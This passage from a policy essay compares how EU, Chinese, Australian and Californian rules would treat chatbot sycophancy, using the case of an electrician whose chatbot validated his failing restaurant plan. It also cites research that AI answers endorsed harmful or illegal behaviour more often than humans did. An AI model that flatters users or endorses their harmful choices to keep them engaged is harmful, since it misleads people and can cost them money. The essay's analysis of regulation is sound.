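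The phrase "accessible to minors" could also protect some adults, because it describes the chatbot rather than the user. An operator that let teenagers and adults use the same version would have to make it less likely to create dependency in anyone. But the operator could presumably avoid this by building a separate version for teenagers or excluding minors, as American companies have done. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

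### What if SB 1119 had covered everyone?

The American proposal closest to a law that protects all users from the start is Oakland Privacy's request that SB 1119 cover everyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that sycophancy can harm people outside vulnerable groups, which is a reason for that broader coverage. The committee cited Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did.

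Part of the June text could have covered adults with little redrafting. Its definition of "sycophantic" referred to validating "a user's preferences or desires", with no mention of age, and the harms that operators had to assess included financial harm. Other parts, such as notifying parents and cutting users off after two hours, would not have suited adults, and the bill measured emotional harm by its effect on "a reasonable child". Legislators could have extended the duties on sycophancy and risk assessment to adults and kept the rest for minors.

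The June text, extended in this way, would have fit the electrician's case fairly well. He wanted to hear that the restaurant would succeed, and the chatbot validated that desire. A prosecutor would still have had to show that the chatbot's agreement with him mainly served engagement and was likely to substantially impair his decision, but not that he would otherwise have kept his money. The enacted wording would have helped him much less, because the chatbot was never effusive.

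The table compares how these rules would apply to the electrician. Its entries are predictions, because no court or regulator appears to have decided a similar case.

| Rule | Would it cover his chatbot? | What would an authority have to prove? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a changed decision and significant harm | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
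| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes | An interface likely to manipulate him or distort his economic behaviour | 6% of turnover |
| China's Interim Measures | Only if it is a companion | Excessive catering, or inducing an unreasonable decision that harmed him | About $15,000, plus possible closure |
| Australia's codes | Not for an adult | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SB 1119, June text, extended to adults | Probably | Validation that served engagement and was likely to impair his decision | $15,000 per intentional violation |

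### Clarity, proof and free expression

The rules that are easiest for an operator to follow don't address the electrician's problem. A company can check whether its cancellation button is hidden or whether its chatbot keeps talking after a user asks to leave, but it can't tell from China's text how much catering is "excessive", just as a company in New York can't tell how much praise is flattery. Article 5 of the AI Act defines more precisely what an authority must prove, but a company may not know whether it has broken the ban until somebody has measured the harm.

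That requirement of harm makes Article 5 hard to enforce, but it also makes it less of a threat to free speech. Under the AI Act, a chatbot may flatter a novelist or take someone's side in a quarrel as long as this is unlikely to cause serious harm. A rule without a harm test would catch more sycophancy but also more harmless conversation. The Digital Fairness Act limits the threat to free speech differently, by regulating only commercial practices.

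China's rules combine limits on sycophancy with political censorship. Article 8 lists excessive catering to users alongside content that spreads rumours, promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values". The same regulator enforces all of it, and Latham & Watkins advise that providers will need to check training data and filter outputs to comply. A provider that must stop its chatbot from agreeing too readily with users and from contradicting the government could easily satisfy both rules by making the chatbot correct users towards the official view. Legislators elsewhere could copy the clauses on manipulation without the political ones, but they should recognise how easily a government can use a duty to correct users for censorship.

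American courts would probably scrutinise a ban on chatbots flattering adults more strictly than European courts would. The US could therefore borrow the EU's model more easily for commercial manipulation, which American consumer law already covers, than for flattery in general.

### Have rules for children ever become rules for everyone?

No country or state appears to have turned a chatbot rule for minors into one that protects adults from sycophancy or manipulation. California came closest with a draft of SB 243 that limited engagement tactics, but legislators dropped the limit.

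The EU's general law, the Digital Fairness Act, did not grow out of its children's law, though the timing can suggest that it did. The Commission proposed the children's law in September 2026 and the general one in November, but the European Parliament had called for rules on addictive design in 2023, and the Commission's president ordered work on them in September 2024. Child safety did bring the general law extra support, since the chairs of an expert panel on children's online safety called it a key opportunity to protect young people. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

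However, even though the act is meant for everyone, its proposed advertising rules kept more of the protection for children than of the protection for vulnerable adults. The option that the Commission's impact assessment preferred included a broad ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposed article on advertising omits this ban and instead covers minors and the use of sensitive data such as health information.

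American privacy law has a longer history. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998 to limit how websites collect data from children under 13, but almost three decades later it has not passed a comprehensive privacy law for adults. The children's law may even have reduced the pressure for one by dealing with the most sympathetic cases.

A 2013 California law let minors delete things they had posted online, and the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents of every age a broader right to have businesses delete their data. But the earlier law doesn't seem to have caused the later one. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy for everyone, and legislators passed the 2018 act in exchange for his withdrawing it. The public was also angry about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained millions of Facebook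 users' data for political campaigns.

In 2005, Chinese regulators planned to reduce in-game rewards for anyone who played video games for more than three hours at a time. Adult players objected, and when the system took effect nationally in 2007, it applied only to minors. Adults may resist protection from a product they enjoy, and officials can easily satisfy them by limiting the rules to minors. A general rule on chatbots could be narrowed in the same way, particularly if it made them less pleasant to talk to.

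The California case is the most useful of these for supporters of a general rule, because a ballot threat also helped produce SB 1119. Mactaggart's initiative covered adults from the start, so legislators had to bargain over adults' rights, whereas Common Sense Media's initiative and the law that followed it were about children.
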